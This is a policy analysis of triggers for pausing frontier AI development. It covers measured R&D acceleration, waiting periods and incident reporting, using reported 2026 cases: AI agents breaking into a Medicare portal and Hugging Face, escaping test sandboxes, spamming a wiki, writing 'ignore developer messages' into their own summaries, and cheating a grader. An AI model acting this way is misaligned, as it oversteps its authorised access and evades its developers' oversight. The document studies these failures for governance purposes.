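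In March, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. In one trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

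METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which the company cited in its February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk and asked for more leading indicators. A survey like this can't support a pause threshold, especially if respondents know that a high enough answer would stop their work. A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI, although researchers may be reluctant to give up their tools.

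Anthropic also gives every new model the same test, in which the model must speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

This measure comes closest of the four to a usable threshold because the task stays fixed, anyone with access can repeat it, and there is a human baseline. A developer could have required an outside review once a model beat the human score. But the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic cautions against reading it as a speedup of real training. The test also doesn't involve deciding what to work on, where Anthropic thinks people still have the advantage.

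The fourth measure does address that kind of judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone down an unproductive path. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the answers. Mythos Preview proposed the better next step in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier.

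Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had done badly. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An equal mix of the two kinds would give about 42%, so the score depends heavily on which moments go into the test. With 129 cases, the score also has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. To use this score as a threshold, a company would need a larger, representative sample and human judges to check the AI judge's verdicts.

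Even good measurements of individual tasks would not show how fast AI as a whole is improving, because speeding up one part of a process moves the bottleneck elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, found that human review of code became a bottleneck as AI wrote more of it. These bottlenecks also make task measurements useful as early signs, since researchers' work can speed up well before their models start improving faster.

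Citing these trends, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt frontier development, and said it expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It noted that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

Some coverage made this sound stronger. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) described the company as urging an industry-wide pause, while Scientific American reported that companies should be ready to slow down. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw both sincere belief and "some marketing" in the piece, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

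### A threshold met by expectation

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to measure overall progress. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal test results, compute and staffing data, and surveys. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

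The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Estimates this imprecise can't show whether a company has passed a twofold speedup. They could probably show that a company had not reached a fivefold speedup, which is an advantage of OpenAI's higher threshold, but that threshold also fires later.

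Anthropic's own estimates were just as close to the threshold. In August it said publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of two. In the private version of the report, its central estimate was just under two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

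On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

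The word "expect" in Anthropic's policy made this possible. Test scores improve only after the research that improves them, and Anthropic admitted that it had not identified a significant past acceleration until after it happened. Under a rule like OpenAI's lagging indicator, Anthropic would have had to keep waiting.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Zinner notes that the redactions included forecasts for future models. The secrecy is less worrying in this case because Anthropic declared the threshold met, against its apparent commercial interest. It would be much more worrying if a company announced that it expected no such doubling.

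Anthropic did not have to stop development when it met the threshold. It plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, carry out ambitious security research, and test its models' alignment systematically. Whether it must also delay development depends on evidence about its competitors.

Readers of METR's findings disagreed about how much time was left. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, argued that a simple extrapolation pointed to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also thought full self-improvement might be less than a year away and stressed that METR had seen no clear bottleneck. Lorica agreed that the finding was significant but noted that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work.

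### A fixed wait instead of a measurement

A developer can avoid much of this measurement problem by slowing the research loop whether or not it has detected a speedup. In November, Amodei proposed that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. The trigger is the end of training, which is much easier to observe than a doubling of progress.

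The wait matters more as research gets faster. Suppose a developer took 20 weeks per generation in 2024, as in OpenAI's example, and that all research stops during the wait. The table shows the resulting pace as a multiple of the 2024 pace.

| Pace without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 times | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 5.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

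Even if research were instant, a 14-day wait would hold progress to 10 times the 2024 pace, and a 60-day wait would hold it to 2.3 times. Amodei compared the idea to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction.

Research would continue during the wait, because the developer could keep using its previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, since the previous model is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by this estimate the legally required wait he proposes would add about four months.

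The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing the 14-day offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He supposed that six more generations might separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability, and six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

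Amodei, who opposes a general pause, called the wait a small first step and an experiment, and said Anthropic might lengthen it. The gap between 14 days and 60 also reflects pressure from competitors and investors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, whereas a legal requirement would slow all the companies it covered. Amodei can therefore consistently ask for a longer wait in law than Anthropic will accept alone, although this doesn't make the 14-day wait more effective.

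The wait also gives evaluators time to examine a model before it starts to influence its successor. METR's evaluations take long enough that a 14-day wait leaves little or no time to act on the results. With 60 to 90 days, a developer could run longer tests and decide how to respond to what they find.

A fixed wait still requires some judgement. Anthropic's rule covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and bars its use in research aimed at making future models more capable. Someone has to decide which models qualify and when training has ended, since developers often keep adjusting a model afterwards. Safety research can also make models more capable, so a determined team might get around the rule. But an auditor with access to the company's logs could check most of this, which is more than anyone can currently do for a claim that progress has doubled.

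## Triggers that fire on incidents

An incident trigger fires on a failure, misuse or harm that has already happened. Using one avoids arguments over how fast research is speeding up or what a model might do in the wrong hands. In the earlier cost example, though, it did better than a leading trigger only if more than about 84% of the harm was still avoidable when it fired. That share can shrink while people are finding out what happened.

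### From event to action

Before an incident can stop work, someone has to detect it, judge how serious it is, work out which model was responsible, and tell a person who can act. Most of these delays are now public for one incident. In November 2026 the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about an OpenAI agent that broke into a health statistics portal in June.

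OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into the portal of Services Australia, which runs the public insurance scheme Medicare, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient-level records. The table combines dates from that article and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

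| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the national signals agency | 88 |
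| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

More than half of the 92 days had passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, which it found only because it was reviewing old runs after the break-in at Hugging Face. It took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, the company wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, and now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The prime minister complained about the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In October, OpenAI conceded that it had mishandled the breach (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*).

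The government took the last nine days. Staff checked the inbox once a day, a weekend followed, and technical teams spent time confirming that the flaw was real. A deadline for developers would not have shortened those nine days. If METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is right, the best models' time horizon would grow by about 80% in 92 days.

Incidents were often detected late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its models misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The four published most recently happened in June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. The automated grader did not consistently flag this and marked some of the answers correct. Bengio, quoted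 in the article, warned that a scoring program that misses a cheat still rewards the model, which makes such cheats more likely.

Late discovery also distorts any trigger based on a count. A trigger set at ten published incidents in a quarter would have fired on the events of April to June, but only well after the quarter ended. The most recent months look safer than they were because some of their incidents are still undiscovered. Epidemiologists face the same problem with recent case counts, but they know roughly how long test results take to arrive.

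A count of incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that OpenAI and outside experts went through logs from earlier in the year only after the Hugging Face break-in. A developer that never searched its logs would have counted fewer incidents. If a high enough count triggered a pause, developers would have a reason not to search.

### Disputes over what happened

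People may disagree about whether an event counts even after someone has found it. In September a group of independent researchers, the Nightingale Collective, documented roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known for weeks but had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI regarded the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model had acted against its developer's intentions, but had no standard for when to report misalignment.

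Even a published standard can give inconsistent results. The OECD's public monitor distinguishes an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm, from an AI incident, in which harm has occurred. Its entry on *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), about hidden instructions that hijack AI agents, labelled one news article a hazard and another an incident. The first article discussed possible attacks, while the second also mentioned emails that an agent had already sent without permission.

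METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* sorts incidents into four severity tiers by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the model, regardless of the damage it did. That scale seems better for predicting loss of control, because an agent that quietly defeats its monitoring and then does nothing harmful is more worrying than one that makes a damaging mistake in plain view. But a scale based on damage is easier to defend in public, because people can see the damage.

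In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Directorate presented this as an example of goal misalignment, the same general fault that OpenAI found in its own agents. The harm was too minor to justify pausing frontier development, so an incident trigger needs a severity threshold, and people will dispute the cases near it.

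An incident can't trigger a pause for one developer until it is clear whose models caused it. Hugging Face knew only that unknown AI models had hacked it, and OpenAI's staff learned that their own models had broken out when Hugging Face publicly disclosed the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers later found traces of agents "seemingly built by OpenAI" on more websites.

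People also have to agree on the cause, since that determines whether a pause would help. Anthropic said that three cases in which its models hacked outside companies involved a contractor's misconfigured test, which had mistakenly given the models internet access. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts think basic controls would have prevented many of these incidents. If they are right, the remedy is better security, and stopping training would achieve little. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both weak controls and capabilities that had grown faster than the company expected.

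Chen's answer is more convincing. Almost any accident involves some ordinary mistake, so a developer that accepted "we misconfigured the test" as a reason to carry on would rarely find an incident that justified a pause. Also, the same misconfiguration would have done no harm with a model that could not hack.

In response to its incidents, OpenAI blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out a procedure for detecting, triaging, investigating, containing and reporting incidents. The procedure does not require the company to stop development, whatever the investigation finds.

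### Reporting deadlines

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, a code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI added a voluntary reporting process in September.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
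| California, SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
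| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| OpenAI's voluntary process | Misalignment that its staff judge worth disclosing | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases that involve outsiders |

None of these rules requires a pause. They specify an indicator and a threshold, two of the four parts of a trigger, but the action that follows is a report. The EU comes closest to requiring a pause. Developers that sign the code promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, and a serious incident can force them to revisit that judgement. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, but it decides case by case.

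The legal definitions leave out much of what happened in 2026. California's definition would probably not cover the Medicare breach, which killed and injured nobody and, as far as the published record shows, deceived no one at OpenAI. The breach also fell far short of a catastrophe, which OpenAI's framework defines for legal purposes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The posts on the German wiki don't fit the European categories cleanly either, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

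California's clause on deception is the one most likely to cover an early warning sign. Fried and Sabin describe an unreleased model from the Astra family that wrote instructions into its own summaries of earlier work, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. That looks like a model working around its developer's controls, but someone would still have to decide whether it had materially raised the risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would make that decision first.

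Even where a deadline applies, it starts only when the developer knows about the incident. If the 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare breach from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 57 days after the breach instead of 83. Under the 15-day rule, it would have heard after 69 days. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, but a rule requiring developers to monitor their agents closely might have eliminated most of them.

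### What a clean record can prove

For rare disasters, a record without incidents is much weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, though a developer may cite one to argue that its models are safe.

Suppose a disaster has the same probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians set this chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

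*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. A developer with 1,000 clean runs can therefore be 95% confident only that the risk is below 0.3% per run. If the risk were 0.3%, the developer should expect 300 disasters in the next 100,000 runs. To be equally confident that the risk is below one in a million per run, it would need about three million clean runs.

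The true risk may be far lower than the bound, and a developer may have other good reasons to think so, such as the model being too weak to do the damage. The calculation shows only that the clean record adds little to those reasons.

In practice the evidence is usually weaker still, because runs are rarely independent. If a developer runs the same model 50 times on each of 20 tasks, and it behaves much the same way each time it repeats a task, the 1,000 runs amount to about 20 trials, and the bound rises to 14%. Missed incidents also weaken the evidence. If monitoring catches only one incident in ten, the 3/*n* becomes 30/*n*, and 1,000 runs with no detected incidents are consistent with a risk of about 3% per run. OpenAI's 19 cases suggest that this correction can be large, since its record for June looked much cleaner in July than in October.

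For a catastrophe, the relevant trial may be a whole generation of models, because a new model can do things its predecessor could not. Ten generations without a catastrophe would still be consistent with a 26% chance in each. Bringing that bound below 4%, the break-even risk for a pause in the earlier cost example, would take about 75 such generations. By then, the first few would provide almost no evidence about the latest.

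### Near misses and the lesson of Texas City

Near misses happen more often than disasters, so evaluators can count them. Suppose that in 1,000 runs a model gets past its first barrier 20 times, and a second barrier stops it every time. Those 20 stops are still consistent with a second barrier that fails 14% of the time. Since the model gets past the first barrier in 2% of runs, it could get past both in about 0.3% of runs (2% × 14%), the same bound as before.

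The near misses do show how much depends on the second barrier, which the developer can now test directly. If it stages 300 realistic attempts and the barrier stops them all, the barrier's failure rate is probably below 1%. Multiplying that by the 2% of runs that get past the first barrier gives an overall risk of about 0.02% per run, one fifteenth of the original bound. This calculation ignores uncertainty about the 2% and assumes that a model that gets past the first barrier is no more likely to get past the second. That assumption may be fair for a leaking pipe, but a model that reasons its way around one control may well reason its way around the next.

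Oil refiners learned which near misses to count after a 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP had rewarded low injury rates there and paid little attention to leaks. AI developers would make a similar mistake if they judged containment by the number of user complaints. Complaints are easy to count and may fall as a product improves, but they have little to do with whether an agent can escape from a test environment.

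After the explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board recommended that the industry agree on a common set of leading and lagging indicators. The American Petroleum Institute published a four-tier set in 2010. The table adds a rough equivalent for AI.

| Tier | Refinery | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large release of hazardous material, such as one that kills or seriously injures someone | A model's actions cause serious harm outside the company |
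| 2 | A smaller release | A model breaks into an outside system but does little damage |
| 3 | A relief valve opens, or a process leaves its safe limits | Monitoring stops a model that has already got past another control |
| 4 | Safety inspections are overdue | Nobody monitors some of the training runs |

The Medicare breach belongs in the second tier of this scale. First-tier events are the strongest evidence and the easiest to compare between companies, but they are rare. The fourth tier has plenty of data, but a refinery can be up to date on every inspection and still have an explosion.

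Developers could also pair a leading and a lagging indicator for each control, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommends. The leading indicator shows whether staff are keeping the control in working order, and the lagging indicator records when it fails. For a test environment, a developer could track the share of scheduled escape tests that the environment withstands and the number of real escapes. If the environment passes every test and models still escape, the tests are wrong, which neither figure would show by itself.

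The third tier supports Hopkins's doubts about the leading and lagging labels. When a relief valve opens, the process has failed but the valve has worked. Whether this event is called leading or lagging, a plant that stops recording it loses its best source of warnings.

### Counting misuse

Criminal use of AI accounts for more incidents than accidents do, and the number rose quickly in the autumn of 2026. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The Centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, though not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

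Japan has a firmer count. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52.

Chance can't explain a rise of that size, and a trigger set at, say, three times the usual rate would have fired within days. It's unclear whether it should have, because Japan's regulator counts breaches regardless of the tools the attackers used. Many of these attacks probably involved AI, but nobody has published the share. A single flaw in widely used software or a change in how readily companies report breaches could also produce a jump.

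Even a perfect count of AI-assisted attacks would not show which model the attackers used. The British agency found that attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. When access is resold, the developer may see only an ordinary customer. Use of an open model may leave no record, and pausing the model's development would not recall copies already downloaded.

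Misuse counts are a poor trigger for halting the training of new models. They make more sense as a trigger for delaying releases or tightening access, because release and access are how criminals get hold of a model. They also suit harms that build up over many small cases, such as fraud.

### Do incidents persuade people more than trends?

Decision-makers may be readier to act on an incident than on a rising trend, because an incident is concrete. Two events in the summer of 2026 seem to support this. In June, Anthropic used research trends to argue for being able to slow or halt frontier development, and Mollick thought the argument was partly marketing.

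On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A week later, employees of several frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei and staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day.

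OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and later said that companies might have to pace AI development, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. Altman has the power to stop training, and his comments are direct testimony that an incident affected him in a way earlier warnings had not.

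The sequence still doesn't prove that the breach produced the support. A letter with more than a thousand signatures from rival companies probably took longer than a week to organise. The breach may have brought in more signatories, but nobody knows how many would have signed without it. The letter also had an advantage over Anthropic's argument because it came from employees across the industry rather than from one company with something to sell. And its signatories asked for tools that might be used one day, which is much easier to support than a halt.

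The letter's signatories were asking about automated AI development, the same trend Anthropic had described in June, and the sentence MLex quotes doesn't mention keeping agents inside test environments. OpenAI's endorsement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, looked ahead to a time when acceleration "may be so high" that the world would need to pace it. Much of the argument therefore still rested on the trend, and some of the July signatories may have been persuaded by what they read in June.

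Australia offers somewhat better evidence because the government there was clearly responding to the incident. After the Medicare breach, it set up a taskforce and government agencies carried out a rapid review. Information Age reports that the breach also gave the government "more fuel" for AI safety legislation planned for 2027, which suggests that ministers already favored legislating. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations. The breach drew this response although no one has found that it exposed any patient's records. Trends had not prompted a comparable response from the Australian government, but one country's reaction to one breach is weak evidence for a general rule.

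Even if incidents persuade people more, an incident may persuade them to address the wrong risk. Governments that respond to a breach of a health portal will probably improve the security of health portals. That is worth doing, but it would do nothing to prevent an attack with a biological weapon, and the first such incident might be the catastrophe itself.

### When incidents become routine

Incidents can also have less effect when they repeat. OpenAI's reason for keeping quiet about the wiki was that it resembled earlier cases, which implies that a repeated failure is less newsworthy than a first one. For safety, a repeat is usually more significant, since it shows that the first case was not a fluke. Mowshowitz, writing about an earlier set of OpenAI's disclosures, thought that observers had already "become numb", expecting models to be misaligned and objecting only when the misalignment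 got in the way of a planned deployment.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). After some flights, engineers found damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. Challenger broke apart on the programme's 25th flight, in January 1986. By the formula above, the 24 safe flights before it were consistent with a chance of disaster of up to about 12% per flight, so the record had never justified the confidence people drew from it.

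A trigger based on growth from one quarter to the next can miss a large, steady rise in incidents. Suppose it fires only when incidents triple in a quarter. If they double every quarter, they increase 16-fold in a year and the trigger never fires. A fixed threshold would fire, but developers will object that they are running many more agents than before, so the higher count may reflect more use rather than less safety.

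The objection is reasonable for harms that people weigh against the benefits of use, such as faulty code, but it fails for catastrophes. If each escape from a test environment has a small chance of ending in disaster, ten times as many escapes carry roughly ten times the risk, no matter how many other runs were uneventful.

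## OpenAI's training pause of summer 2026

OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer of 2026 after both kinds of warning. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and tests suggested that a different model, Astra, might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The earlier dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the breach, and the later ones from press coverage and the company's announcements.

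| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a cyber test; staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the breach, and containment begins |
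| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the breach |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week training pause, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | The large run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
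| 20 September | An agent in a training run reaches the public internet |
| By 26 September | OpenAI pauses all training of its most capable models |
| 1 October | Training resumes |

### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had three warnings before agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. By 26 May, 46 days before the breach, one of its teams had seen an agent get internet access it was not supposed to have. The alert on 27 June came 14 days before the breach, and the discovery on 5 July six days before. When another alert came on 19 July, OpenAI took about a day to stop the test, so by the lead-time formula all three earlier warnings came early enough.

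But no rule obliged anyone to act on them. In June the on-call staff traced the alert to a cyber test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. In July they treated a compromised system as a security fault, fixed it and resumed testing two days later. The leaks at Texas City were similar evidence, recorded but not tied to any threshold. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

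Stopping the June test might not have prevented the breach. Some of the agents involved had been trained while others were already misusing the internal system, and those trained agents might have behaved the same way in a later test. An effective response would probably have had to cover training as well.

OpenAI's misjudgement of the model's capability also made the incident harder to detect. Constantin reported that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that monitors only the models it considers dangerous will miss incidents involving models it has underestimated.

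The breach also happened during a capability test. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, as testers normally do, so collecting a leading indicator led to the harm. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, delaying a release would not have stopped it.

### An undisputed event and a disputed trigger

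After 21 July, nobody seriously disputed that the breach had happened, but people disagreed about whether it met OpenAI's condition for halting development. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, quoted several experts who thought it did. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said a plain reading of the definition covered the breach.

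The same expert also saw room for doubt, because the definition refers to exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws in this case included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company was reviewing it with outside advisers.

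The doubt about severity affects only half of the definition. The other half covers new kinds of attack that a model devises from only a broad goal, and it doesn't mention severity. OpenAI later reported that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". The models were trying to solve test exercises, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI could still have argued that the attack wasn't new enough, or that it took many agents running on two models and neither model could have done it alone. These arguments look weaker than the case for calling the main model Critical, but they aren't absurd. Under the framework, the decision was OpenAI's to make.

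OpenAI never announced whether it had designated the model behind the breach as Critical. In September it described Astra as the first model to receive that designation, which implies that the model behind the breach had not. Yet on 25 July, the day Nolan's article appeared, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of that model and of others derived from it. This was roughly what the Critical threshold would have required, though OpenAI did not say that any of these models had crossed it.

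People can therefore agree that an event happened but disagree about whether it meets the trigger for a pause. Lagging indicators give firmer evidence of what happened, but that helps little if the trigger depends on what the event implies about a model's general ability. By contrast, a trigger worded as "a model breaks into another organisation's systems" would have been met as soon as OpenAI confirmed its models' role.

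In a similar dispute in February, safety experts said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model at the High level. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which this one had not been shown to do. Nolan notes that the models in the July breach reportedly operated independently for days.

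### Acting on Astra before the verdict

On 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra, which was only that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. Under a rule-out standard, that was enough to trigger a response. OpenAI published the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

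The firm designation came 25 days after that announcement. Under an ordinary threshold, the less secure work could have continued during those 25 days. If OpenAI had applied the same standard to the model behind the breach, it probably could not have ruled out Critical in July.

Several tests supported the designation. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model OpenAI had released, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

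A sceptic could have disputed this verdict too, because the definition refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI published only a few examples. But OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a finding that required burdensome safeguards, although announcing an exceptionally capable model does bring some publicity.

OpenAI's response was narrower than the halt its framework describes. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's statement of 18 August, some Astra training and tests met the new requirements and continued, while "a significant number" of workloads stayed paused. The framework arguably allows this, since the halt only has to last until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. On that reading, a company could end the required halt almost at once by specifying the safeguards on the day it announced the finding.

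### Comparing the signals

| Signal | How clear it was | How quickly OpenAI acted | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts of 27 June and 5 July | Staff could see misuse of internal systems, but senior staff did not grasp its significance | Same day in July; no stop in June | One internal system, with cyber tests paused until 7 July |
| Hugging Face breach | Undisputed as an event, disputed as a trigger | 7 days after the breach ended, but about a day after the alert | The test, then all work on the main model, then two weeks of wider training |
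| Astra's test results | Uncertain until 1 September | Within a day of the first conclusion | Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
| Misalignment in unreleased models | No published measure or threshold | Unknown | Probably contributed to the hold on the largest run |

OpenAI responded to the tests at least as quickly as to the breach, although the test results were less certain. This is probably in part because someone was responsible for the tests and a threshold was set from the start, so people were already waiting for the scores and knew what they would have to do if one was high. The response to the breach took longer mainly because OpenAI didn't know about it. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

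The breach led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on all its latest models intended for release, whereas Astra's results restricted work on only one model. This makes sense because a breach exposes weaknesses in an environment that many models share, while a test score is evidence about a single model.

### How the large run restarted

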